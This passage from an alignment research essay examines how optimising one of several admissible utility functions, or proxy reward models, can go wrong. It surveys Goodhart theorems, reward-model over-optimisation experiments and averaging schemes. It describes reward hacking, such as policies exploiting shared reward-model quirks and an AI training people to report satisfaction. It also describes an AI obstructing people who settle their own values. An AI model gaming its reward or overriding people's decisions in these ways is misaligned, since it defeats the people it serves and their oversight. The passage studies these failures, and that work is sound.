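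How bad it is to fall back to the average depends on which outcomes are averaged. For an AI that can rearrange the world, the average possible outcome may be far worse than leaving things alone. Marklund and colleagues assume this in their theory of catastrophe, in which the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing to the designer and the starting point is worth much more. For example, an electricity company whose coding agent does nothing still has a working grid. If e1 mostly determines which outcome the search picks, the AI is little different from Marklund and colleagues' superintelligent robot with a random reward function.

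Some arbitrary choices are more likely than others to produce a heavy tail. Shifting weight between two values that both functions include gives e the same kind of tail as S, since S contains those values too. Extending a concept is riskier. For example, if only u1 counts software copies as people, e1 grows with the number of copies and can become larger than anything in S.

### What the theorems assume

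Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both parts of this account for an AI that picks at random among outcomes scoring at least t. Their score is the sum of a true value V and an error X, which can be replaced here by S and e1 respectively.

The expected S returns to its ordinary average as t grows if three conditions hold besides independence:

- S has a finite average.
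- e1 is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent draws have a huge sum, one draw accounts for nearly all of it.
- S has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some p above 1, the chance that S exceeds t, multiplied by tᵖ, becomes negligible next to the chance that e1 exceeds t.

The expected value of S instead grows without limit if S has a finite average and no upper bound, and e1 has a light enough tail. Light enough means that, as t grows, the probability that e1 exceeds t + 1 becomes vanishingly small compared with the probability that it exceeds t. A normal distribution meets this condition.

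This second result describes only the limit. The example with 1% unfamiliar outcomes meets its conditions, because e1 is a mixture of two normal distributions and is independent of S. Even so, the expected S drops from 2.57 to 0.52 before rising indefinitely.

Independence between the error and the true value is the assumption most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error averages zero whatever the true value is, but is large only when that value lies between −1 and 1. The highest scores all come from that band, so the true value never gets above 1, even though the error has a light tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* adds that ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are harder to evaluate. It also warns that real optimisation differs from picking at random among options above a threshold.

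Developers often train language models with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may fail to contain the problem when the score has a heavy tail. A model can behave as before almost all the time and, with a probability of about 1/t, produce something that scores t. This adds about one point to its average score however large t is, while the measured departure shrinks towards zero as t grows.

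El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through several pairs of distributions for the goal and the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law, the expected goal rises as selection on the measure becomes stricter, then falls back to where it started. Among the top scorers, the goal and the measure become negatively correlated, because an outcome with a lower goal value needs a larger discrepancy to pass the threshold, and a power-law discrepancy that passes tends to overshoot in proportion to its size.

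They derive a rough rule from this for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, one shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is for heavy tails and doesn't always hold. In one of their examples with two power laws, problems start only at about the top one in four million, though a strong optimiser would select far more narrowly than that.

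### Benign, weak and strong effects

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) later drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They call the effect benign if the correlation with the goal disappears among the top scores but the goal still rises to its maximum, weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if the expected goal falls to its minimum. The table applies these names to S and e.

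| Shared part S | Arbitrary part e | Expected S as t grows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with less variance | Rises without limit | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of S | Levels off below 1 | Weak |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent of S | Rises, then returns to its average | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, larger where S is small | Falls to its minimum | Strong |

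El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call the third row strong, because they define the terms by the correlation among top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on how far anyone should optimise general-purpose AI. It uses the terms the same way and orders the cases by how heavy the discrepancy's tail is compared with the goal's.

In the last row, a *lighter* power-law tail surprisingly makes S fall faster, because in this example a high e then goes with an even lower S. So checking the tail of e alone isn't enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the goal's expected value falls without limit, although the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. In that case, the discrepancy's tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. Something similar could happen to a synthesis if its arbitrary choices matter most in terrible worlds,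 where people's concepts are least reliable.

### Which of the four variants apply

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal.

**Regressional** effects occur because selecting for a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The t/2 calculation is an example, with e1 as the difference. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also unavoidable when two admissible functions differ at all, though it hardly matters at σ = 0.1.

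**Extremal** effects occur when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. For example, wind speed relates to height differently above a certain layer of the atmosphere. The table of familiar and unfamiliar outcomes shows an extremal effect. Arbitrary choices probably cause this variant more often than the others, because people's preferences don't cover those regions and the designers have to decide how to extend them.

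**Causal** effects require an intervention that changes the relationship it relies on. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may find that the windmills have slowed the wind. A utility function defined directly over states of the world is less open to this problem. But u1 might measure satisfaction by what people say, and u2 by what they feel. The two agree as long as people report their feelings honestly, but an AI that maximises u1 could make them disagree by training people to say they are satisfied whatever they feel. This example assumes that an arbitrary choice has replaced satisfaction with an indicator of it.

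**Adversarial** effects require another agent with its own goals. A company might lobby the designers to settle an open question in its favour, or people might exaggerate how strongly they feel so that the synthesis gives them more weight. Neither S nor e1 describes such an agent, so the model can't be used to analyse this variant until one is added.

### Angles and a stopping rule

The tail theorems treat outcomes as random draws. Karwowski and colleagues explain the same failure geometrically, using their many-dimensional solid of possible policies. They measure how far apart two reward functions are by the angle between them, counting only differences that can affect the agent's choices. At an angle of zero, the functions rank all policies identically. The angle is the same in both directions, so neither function has to be the true one. (Correlation is the cosine of an angle, so a correlation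 of one half corresponds to 60° and one of 0.99 to about 8°.)

They also derive a rule for when to stop optimising. Suppose the agent's next step makes an angle φ with the direction in which its reward function rises fastest. Its gain per unit of distance is then cos φ times the steepest possible gain. A different reward function, tilted away from the step by a further angle θ, changes in proportion to cos(φ + θ), which becomes negative once φ + θ exceeds 90°. This happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. So if every reward function worth considering lies within an angle θ, the agent should stop when

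gain per unit of distance < sin θ × steepest possible gain.

At θ = 30° it stops once a step yields less than half the steepest gain, and at 10° once a step yields less than about 17% of that gain.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents any fall in the true reward, provided θ is large enough for the set to include that reward. If the optimiser's gains also shrink steadily, the rule picks the stopping point with the best worst case. In their experiments it prevented every fall, but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it halts as soon as the value of one function in the set would start to fall, even though most of the others would still rise.

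This rule suits admissible functions rather well, because it protects the whole set without requiring designers to know which member is correct. But they need a value for θ to apply it. For an ordinary proxy, they can estimate θ by comparing the proxy with expert judgements of the true reward. When the choices are arbitrary, θ depends on which functions count as admissible, and people may disagree about that or have no view.

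### When the wrong function leaves things worse than before

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximising a simplified stand-in does harm. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a goal that omits some features of value, and finds their compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if an omitted feature can fall low enough, and too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get.

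Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance**: in every feasible state that is best by true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best state.
- **Actual Balance**: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

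Both results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm comes. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y can't fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, which peaks at 6.64 with about 3.32 of each. An AI that maximises only happiness ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, and a small gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

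Neth notes that the model leaves out proxies that include every feature but weight them wrongly, which is how admissible functions usually differ from one another. To extend the example to these proxies, suppose the AI maximises w·x + (1 − w)·y. The best state then has 2ˣ = 20w and 2ʸ = 20(1 − w), until beauty reaches zero.

| Weight w on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | Value by equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
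| 50% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 70% | 3.81 | 2.58 | 6.39 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 90% | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 95% or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If the world starts with 3 of each, its value by equal weights is 6. Optimising with any weight from 50% to just under 80% raises that value, and optimising with any weight above 80% lowers it. A natural way to adapt Neth's second condition to arbitrary choices is therefore to ask whether the best outcome by one admissible function is worse than the present by another.

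Answering that question also doesn't require a true utility function. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank. Neth points out that this ranking can be incomplete. A person who can't say how much beauty is worth may still be certain that a happy world without beauty would be worse than today's.

### Two functions and no target

These utility functions differ from ordinary proxies in what e is worth. When a school maximises test results, the part of the score that comes from drilling has no value, because everyone knows that the results stand for learning. But if u1 is admissible, e1 has its full value under u1. An outcome with S and e1 both at t/2 is worth t by one reasonable reading of the person's values and t/2 by another. This difference is a disagreement between the two readings, and it counts as a loss only under whichever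 function the designers rejected, since each function is a proxy for the other.

The usual remedies for a bad proxy don't work here. Better measurement reduces a proxy's error, but it can't reduce e1 if the person's preferences don't determine it. Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. With two admissible functions, things can get worse according to u2 while still improving according to u1, and the person may have no preference about which function to use.

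Yet the heavy-tailed case is alarming even without a target. Suppose there are a hundred admissible functions whose arbitrary parts are independent of each other, and the AI maximises u1 until S is back at its average. Judged by the other ninety-nine, the result is no better than an outcome drawn at random, which is reason to object even without knowing which of the hundred is true.

The symmetry between the functions can also fail. Suppose e1 has a heavy tail and e2 a light one. Maximising u1 then leaves S near its average, whereas maximising u2 raises both S and e2. That seems a good reason to choose u2, since every admissible function includes S. But measured by u1, choosing u2 causes a huge loss, because the AI passes up options where e1 is in the hundreds. A designer who compares only the largest regrets could therefore favour u1, the function with the heavier tail.

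How much belongs in S also depends on which functions count as admissible. If somebody persuades the designers to admit a function that, unlike the rest, gives no weight to animals, concern for animals moves out of S and into the arbitrary part. The share of the score common to every function shrinks, even though the person's other values have not changed.

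## Experiments with reward models that differ only in arbitrary training choices

Nobody has completed a synthesis of human values, so researchers cannot measure how far two admissible functions diverge under optimisation. The nearest thing they can measure is a reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's answers. It learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

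Many different networks fit the same comparisons about equally well. The random seed, a number that determines such things as the network's starting values and the order of the training data, partly determines which network training produces. Two networks trained with different seeds usually rank ordinary answers similarly, because the comparisons cover such answers. They may rank unusual answers differently, because the comparisons provide little information about them. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so picking a seed resembles making an arbitrary choice in synthesising human values, and the two networks resemble two admissible utility functions.

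The simplest way to optimise for a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers, and the one with the highest score wins. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher on average. Researchers measure the strength of either method by its KL divergence, which is how far the optimised model's behaviour has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over answers from the optimised model, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it is about

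log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.2 for the best of two answers, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

### Recent experiments with several seeds

The newest evidence comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which tested agreement with the Democratic party across three language models, five sequences of training stages and eleven mixtures of training data, all with three seeds. The broad pattern was the same each time, in that training amplified an imbalance in the data, but individual answers and their rewards varied with the seed. This mildly favours Armstrong, who cares about the overall quality of an outcome and not its details. But all the seeds started from the same three pretrained models, and three seeds are too few to reveal a rare failure.

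Individual scores seem less stable. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from the same starting network, with the same data and settings. The models' scores for one correct answer about who created Superman varied widely.

Part of that spread may be harmless. Training usually depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so adding five points to the score of every answer to it has no effect on training. Two reward models can therefore give the Superman answer very different scores and still score the same answer highest in any list. This is the normalisation problem again, and it matters when someone combines several models.

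A more informative test would compare which answers the models pick and how each model scores the others' picks. The best experiment of this kind dates from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated it on recent models.

### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human comparisons. This gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising online posts, holding a helpful conversation and writing factually accurate news summaries.

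The 25 models were nearly interchangeable on familiar data. The largest ones matched the human verdict on 71.4% of pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The table shows the results when one of these models picked the best of n summaries and the others scored its pick.

| Summaries to choose from | Score by the model that picked | Score by models with the same pretraining | Score by models with different pretraining | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
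|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

When choosing the best of 64 summaries, two reward models with different pretraining picked different ones about three quarters of the time. A model's pick beat a random summary by 2.21 points when scored by that model, and still by 1.68 points, 76% as much, when scored by a model with different pretraining. This loosely resembles the 2ε bound, since the outcome changes but most of the value remains.

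The 76% figure also hardly changes with n. It is the same for the best of two summaries as for the best of 64, as the normal-distribution model predicts for two functions with a correlation of 0.76. In the smallest reward models, it falls from 83% to 80%. So within this range, the arbitrary part of the score behaves as if it had a light tail. The regret still grows, from 0.15 points with two summaries to 0.53 with 64, because the total gain grows.

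Changing the fine-tuning seed did less harm than changing the pretraining seed. When scored by a model with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, the selected answer kept 89% of its gain. This fits the earlier argument that extending a concept is riskier than adjusting a weight, because a network acquires most of the concepts it uses to extend the human comparisons to new answers during pretraining. The evidence is only suggestive, because the pretraining seed also changed which sample of text each network saw, and some of the extra harm may come from that difference in text.

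### When the optimisation is stronger

Reinforcement learning moved the language models much farther from their starting point than best-of-n did. Eisenstein and colleagues limited this by subtracting a penalty, λ times the KL divergence, from the reward. They scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. The table gives those scores for language models trained on the conversation task with the smallest reward models.

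| Penalty λ | One reward model | Average of five with the same pretraining | Average of five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

A smaller penalty allows stronger optimisation. As the penalty shrinks, the score with a single reward model rises at first and then collapses. With the largest reward models, it reached 2.32 at λ = 0.025 and fell only to 2.25 at 0.01, so better reward models postponed the collapse. On the summarising task, the reward models also disagreed more about how to rank the same outputs as training went on, especially when the penalty was small and the models had different pretraining. This is the pattern the critics fear, but the drop in the table combines the effect of the seed with mistakes that every small reward model makes.

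Other researchers have measured this rise and fall more precisely by replacing human judges with a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a design in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people's true preferences. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train a "proxy" reward model on those labels. They then optimise for the proxy score while tracking the gold score.

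The newest study to use this design is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest gold score reached as the number of answers increased. That peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

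Their theory explains why. Suppose the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let p be the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Then no method of using M comparisons can gain more than

σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

over a random answer, however hard it optimises. With p = 1 the ceiling is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. An answer that appears in no comparison is worth only the average as far as anyone can tell, so searching among such answers gains nothing on average. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL divergence grow only as fast as log(pM).

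This suggests that an AI synthesising a person's preferences can also gain from them only where they carry information, and that beyond that point it is optimising something other than those preferences.

Gao and colleagues had earlier fitted curves to the rise and fall. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and their gold model had 6 billion. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score is about

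d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n selection, and

d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β), and is back at zero by d = α/β. For instance, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at about the best of 1,400 answers, and all the gain would be gone at about the best of 200 billion. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and halving β doubles both the peak score and the distance d at which it occurs.

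They proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then checked that it held for up to 60,000. The formula therefore predicted results beyond those it was based on, but 60,000 answers is still far fewer than the futures a civilisation could have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits well for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers in that test.

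Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to extremal Goodhart effects, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only slow the score's rise.

More encouragingly, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that optimising a language model five times larger didn't lead to more exploitation of the proxy. The larger model started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The paper tested only two sizes, though, and warns that its curves may break down once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

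### What ensembles fix

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models so that one model's quirk can't decide the outcome alone. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed:

- the average score;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores.

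Suppose four models score an answer at 3 and the fifth scores it at 13, while all five score a second answer at 4.5. The first answer ranks higher by average score, 5 to 4.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 4.5 to 3. The second also ranks higher under the variance penalty, unless the penalty is very small, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 16.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. With accurate labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. The researchers then reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate how often human judges disagree. The improvement rose to as much as 75%, but selecting answers by the ensemble's average score now led to over-optimisation, while using the lowest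 score or the variance penalty did not.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about two and a half times when the language model trained on their average, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty. Training on the average evidently didn't stop the language model from moving towards answers on which the reward models disagreed.

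Eisenstein and colleagues found less benefit from caution. In their experiments with real human comparisons, the plain average usually did at least as well as any alternative. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summarising task. The two experiments may be compatible, since the main results of Coste and colleagues come from small models, often with noisy labels, and the scores of individual models are least reliable under those conditions.

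How the models in an ensemble differ seems to matter more than how one combines them. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. The chosen summary beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an average over fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with an average over pretraining seeds. The second table above shows the same order under stronger optimisation. At λ = 0.025, averaging over fine-tuning seeds did little to stop the score from falling, while averaging over pretraining seeds preserved most of it.

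Using an ensemble also requires choosing how to normalise the models' scores. Adding a constant to one model's scores for a question can change which model gives the lowest score, and so which answer wins. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This is a sensible convention, but the human comparisons don't require it.

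### What ensembles leave unfixed

Some failures persisted with every ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues tried, because all the reward models shared them. In the conversation data, about 8% of answers were lists, and people preferred them no more often than other answers. After reinforcement learning, about half of the answers were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from one of three of its five members. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague sentence is less likely to be wrong.

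Checking where the models disagree doesn't detect such failures. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't reveal an error that every model shares. If all five models give lists two extra points, the scores look exactly as they would if lists really were two points better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

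If the designers' questions or their way of grouping preferences introduce the same mistake into every admissible function, all the functions will approve of the result. Comparing them would show that the arbitrary choices did little harm, but the outcome could still be terrible. That is a reason to keep the outside criteria and final veto that Armstrong allows for, even if the choices he worries about turn out not to matter.

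### From random seeds to human values

These experiments probably understate how far two moral readings could diverge. Changing a random seed alters a network in thousands of small, unintended ways, many of which may cancel out, whereas a decision about whether software copies count as people pushes in the same direction every time it applies. The experiments also treat differences between reward models as errors. There is usually a fact about which of two summaries most people would prefer, but a truly arbitrary choice has no such fact behind it, so differences over it might be legitimate.

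The gold model is also a poor substitute for true preferences because it can score a wrong answer above a right one. Gao and colleagues used a small proxy to pick the best answer to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten answers it picked a sponge, and from 100 it picked a tornado, which the gold model rightly scored much lower. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles, and the gold model scored this slightly above the sponge. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem with their evaluator, which had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models it was judging. Using a different language model as the judge revealed more over-optimisation.

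If admissible utility functions behave like reward models under best-of-n selection, Armstrong's hope looks reasonable. Two AIs that maximised different admissible functions would produce different futures, but each future would still get a large share of the maximum score under the other function. Few people would call a 76% share a disaster. The result would also depend more on getting right what the functions have in common than on the arbitrary choices that separate them.

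If the worry is right, this share will fall as optimisation gets stronger, until one function's score drops while the other's keeps rising. The best-of-64 results show no sign of this in the largest models, but 64 summaries from a well-behaved language model include few strange ones. The reinforcement-learning results are closer to what the worry implies, and they come from optimisation that is still very weak compared with a search through possible futures. To test whether the share holds steady beyond the range tested so far, researchers could repeat the 25-model experiment on current models, with thousands of times as many candidates and every model scoring every other model's pick.

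## Averaging over candidate utility functions

With reward models, averaging several scores usually worked better than relying on one. Designers could treat arbitrary choices in preference synthesis the same way. Instead of picking one admissible utility function, they would list the candidates u1, u2 and so on, give each a weight, and have the AI maximise the mixture

M = p1·u1 + p2·u2 + ...

where the weights p add up to 1. If a person has no view on whether software copies count as people, half the weight could go to a function that counts them and half to one that doesn't.

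The AI treats the weights as if they were probabilities, but a probability normally concerns something that more information could settle. In a discussion below his post *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong prefers to call what he has in mind "fuzziness", because knowing everything about the universe, logic and human brains wouldn't remove it. On this view, the weights express how much influence each function has, and somebody has to choose them.

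Armstrong's post is optimistic about averaging. In his example, a robot has to cross a grid, losing 1 point for each turn and 100 for running over a baby. The grid also contains objects that nobody has told the robot about. From past examples, it learns that people value about one such object in six, at 10 points each. Crushing an unknown object therefore loses 1.67 points on average, so the robot will take one extra turn to avoid it, but not two. People might also be overconfident. Suppose they first say they value one object in twelve, then correct this to one in nine and finally to one in six, when in hindsight they value one in three. A robot that extrapolates from these corrections can use one in three immediately, and will then take up to three extra turns to avoid an object. Armstrong concludes that if an AI properly accounts for all of people's uncertainty, no Goodhart problem remains.

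This robot has a fact to learn, which is what people value in hindsight. When the choice is instead arbitrary, averaging can achieve very little. For example, the earlier mixture of preference satisfaction and pleasure, U(q), changes linearly with q, so averaging U(5%) and U(95%) equally gives exactly U(50%). With the five futures from that example, this leads to the balanced one. Averaging U(5%) and U(45%) equally gives U(25%), which leads to the comfortable one. In both cases, the designers have simply chosen another q by choosing which mixtures to average.

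Armstrong reports a more general version of this result in *All I know is Goodhart*. Let V be the designers' best guess and W the gap between V and the true utility function. If W and −W are always equally likely, the gaps cancel out and the average is V, so the AI maximises V as if the designers were certain of it. He adds that people usually know more about W than this. The owner of a nail factory knows that making as many straight pieces of metal as possible would be worse than carrying on as before, which rules out many possible values of W. One reader replied that this excludes only one bad plan, and that the AI could find another with nearly as high a V.

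### A robot that can go left or right

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) defends averaging even where it looks unfair. In its example, a robot moves along a row of three squares. One reward function, UL, gives it a point for each turn on the left square, and another, UR, does the same for the right square. The robot gives UL a weight of 50.1% and UR a weight of 49.9%. If it maximises the weighted average, it goes left and stays there forever, so UR has no effect on its behaviour.

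He defends the rule by asking what someone who cared only about UR would have agreed to beforehand, when either function was equally likely to get the larger weight. Over 100 turns, always maximising the function with the larger weight gives each function an even chance of 100 points, or 50 on average. Shuttling between the two ends gives each only 25, because the robot spends half its time in the middle. So this person would accept the rule, and would object only after learning that UR had the smaller weight.

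A fairer alternative than shuttling is for the robot to spend 50 turns on the left, cross over once, and spend 49 on the right. Committing to one side beats that by half a point on average, but gives each function a 50% chance of scoring zero. Someone would have to be almost completely indifferent to risk to prefer committing. Armstrong builds that indifference into the example by making the rewards linear.

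He doesn't think real values are like this, and he lists four conditions under which people needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects from a mixture. One is that the AI must use the whole mixture, not just the most likely function. Suppose three functions have weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. One outcome scores 100 on the most likely function and 0 on the others, and a second scores 90 on all three. An AI that maximises only the most likely function picks the first outcome, even though it scores 40 on the mixture and the second scores 90.

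The ideal function must also be among the candidates, and its weight must not be penalised. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to ensure. Learning systems tend to favour simple explanations, and human values are probably complicated. If each extra bit of description halves a function's weight, a function that takes 20 more bits than a crude rival gets about a millionth of the rival's weight. Such a penalty also undermines the agreement between UL and UR, which depended on each function being equally likely to be the heavier one.

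The candidate utility functions must be on a common scale before they are averaged. Otherwise the AI puts its effort into whatever is easy to increase, such as a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives", and neglects the harder work of helping people flourish. With many candidates, some are bound to be unusually easy to maximise.

Finally, if the ideal values have diminishing returns, the candidate utility functions must have them too. In a modified example, once the robot has spent n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(1 + log n). Returns diminish very slowly, yet the best plan now visits both squares infinitely often, whatever positive weights the two functions have. This protection is limited, because the first visit to a square can come very late. If UR has a weight of 1%, the robot stays on the left square until the reward there falls below about 1/99. That takes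 more than 10⁴² turns, which is longer than the present age of the universe even at a trillion turns a second.

Compromise is easier when one action serves both functions. If the robot can also reach a square worth 0.7 by UL and 0.5 by UR, and another worth the reverse, it prefers one of these to either end for any weight on UL from 37.5% to 62.5%. But if one square is worth 1.5 by UL and −0.1 by UR, a robot with 50.1% weight on UL goes there, which is worse by UR than doing nothing. As with the flat and rounded Pareto boundaries described earlier, the result depends on which outcomes the robot can reach as well as on the weights.

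### Why a mixture might still fail

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong's grid-world post, Abram Demski (2019) questions why averaging should prevent Goodhart effects. These effects arise because strongly optimising a nearly right function is unsafe, and a mixture of nearly right functions is still only nearly right. The mixture may be closer to correct and withstand more optimisation, but he sees no reason to expect more than a difference of degree.

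That difference can be large. In the earlier model, each function was the sum of a shared part S and a normally distributed arbitrary part that varied as much as S, and an outcome scoring t by one function had an average S of t/2. If the AI instead maximises the average of a hundred such functions, the arbitrary parts mostly cancel, and an outcome scoring t has an average S of about 0.99t.

With heavy tails, Demski's suspicion is right. If the density of each arbitrary part falls off as 1/e⁴, extreme values of the average are ten thousand times rarer than those of a single arbitrary part, but they still follow the same power law, so a strong enough search will find them. If an outcome scores 10 by the mixture, the most likely reason is that one function's arbitrary part is around 1,000 and the other ninety-nine contribute almost nothing. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the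 candidates share, as happened with lists in the reward-model ensembles.

Demski's most concrete objection is about sacrifice. A weight determines the rate at which the AI trades one function against others, and guarantees no share of the resources. If a function has a weight below one half, the AI may give it the worst possible score because everything else improves enough to compensate. The algebra is short when every function runs from 0 to 1. Let u1 have weight p. The best outcome by u1 scores at least p by the mixture, so the chosen outcome must too. Even if all the other functions give the chosen outcome a perfect 1,

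p·u1 + (1 − p) ≥ p, so u1 ≥ 2 − 1/p.

If u1 has a weight of 90%, it can't fall below 0.89. At 60% it can fall to 0.33, and at 50% or less it has no guaranteed minimum.

Suppose ten candidate utility functions have equal weights. One outcome scores 0.6 on all of them, and another scores 0.7 on nine and 0 on the tenth. The second outcome has the higher average, 0.63 compared with 0.60, so the AI chooses it, even though it ruins the future according to one function and is only modestly better according to the rest. Demski expects this mostly in unfamiliar situations, where the candidates disagree most.

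Demski acknowledges that overlap between the candidates should make the worst case unlikely, and that someone might be able to prove how much protection it gives. A participant in the discussion also thought that an AI would ask people for guidance whenever plausible functions disagreed. Demski replied that asking takes effort, so at some point the AI will have learned all it reasonably can and will then optimise whatever mixture is left. If people's preferences leave a question open, asking them can't settle it, so the AI is at that point from the start.

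In an example from the same discussion, an AI gives 50% weight to a utility function that counts paperclips and 50% to one that counts staples. Maximising this mixture doesn't require making half of each. The AI might look for an object that works as both, which Demski calls a "stapleclip", but if stapleclips are too bulky, it will fill the universe with paperclips alone or staples alone. Suppose a paperclip or a staple takes one unit of matter and a stapleclip takes c units. A universe with N units of matter scores N/2 if it holds only paperclips and N/c if it holds only stapleclips, so stapleclips win only if c is below 2.

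Demski also objects that good guarantees for this kind of reasoning usually assume that the truth is among the candidates. If it isn't, more evidence may not correct a systematic mistake. Suppose outcomes with a predicted value above 0.99 turn out to be worth only 0.5 on average. A well-calibrated system would learn to lower such predictions, but a Bayesian one might not if none of its hypotheses describes the error. He also doubts that a true utility function exists, and without one he finds it unclear how to ask how well a mixture performs.

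Wei Dai raised a different problem in his exchange with Armstrong about the grid-world post. If the AI's values stay fuzzy forever, it may spend vast resources on things that people might have valued but don't. It could also obstruct people who try to make up their own minds, since their settled values would differ from the mixture it maximises. Armstrong replied that he could accept the known loss to avoid a more likely disaster from maximising a single wrong function, especially since he thinks human values have diminishing returns to resources. His reply addresses the waste but not the obstruction. If a person finally decides that software copies aren't people, the AI will still give half its weight to the opposite view.

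### A constructed target and a fragile one

Replying to Demski in the comments, Armstrong said that his research targets a function defined by a constructive process. He argued that the candidates therefore include the correct set of human preferences by definition, as long as the set of possible functions is large enough.

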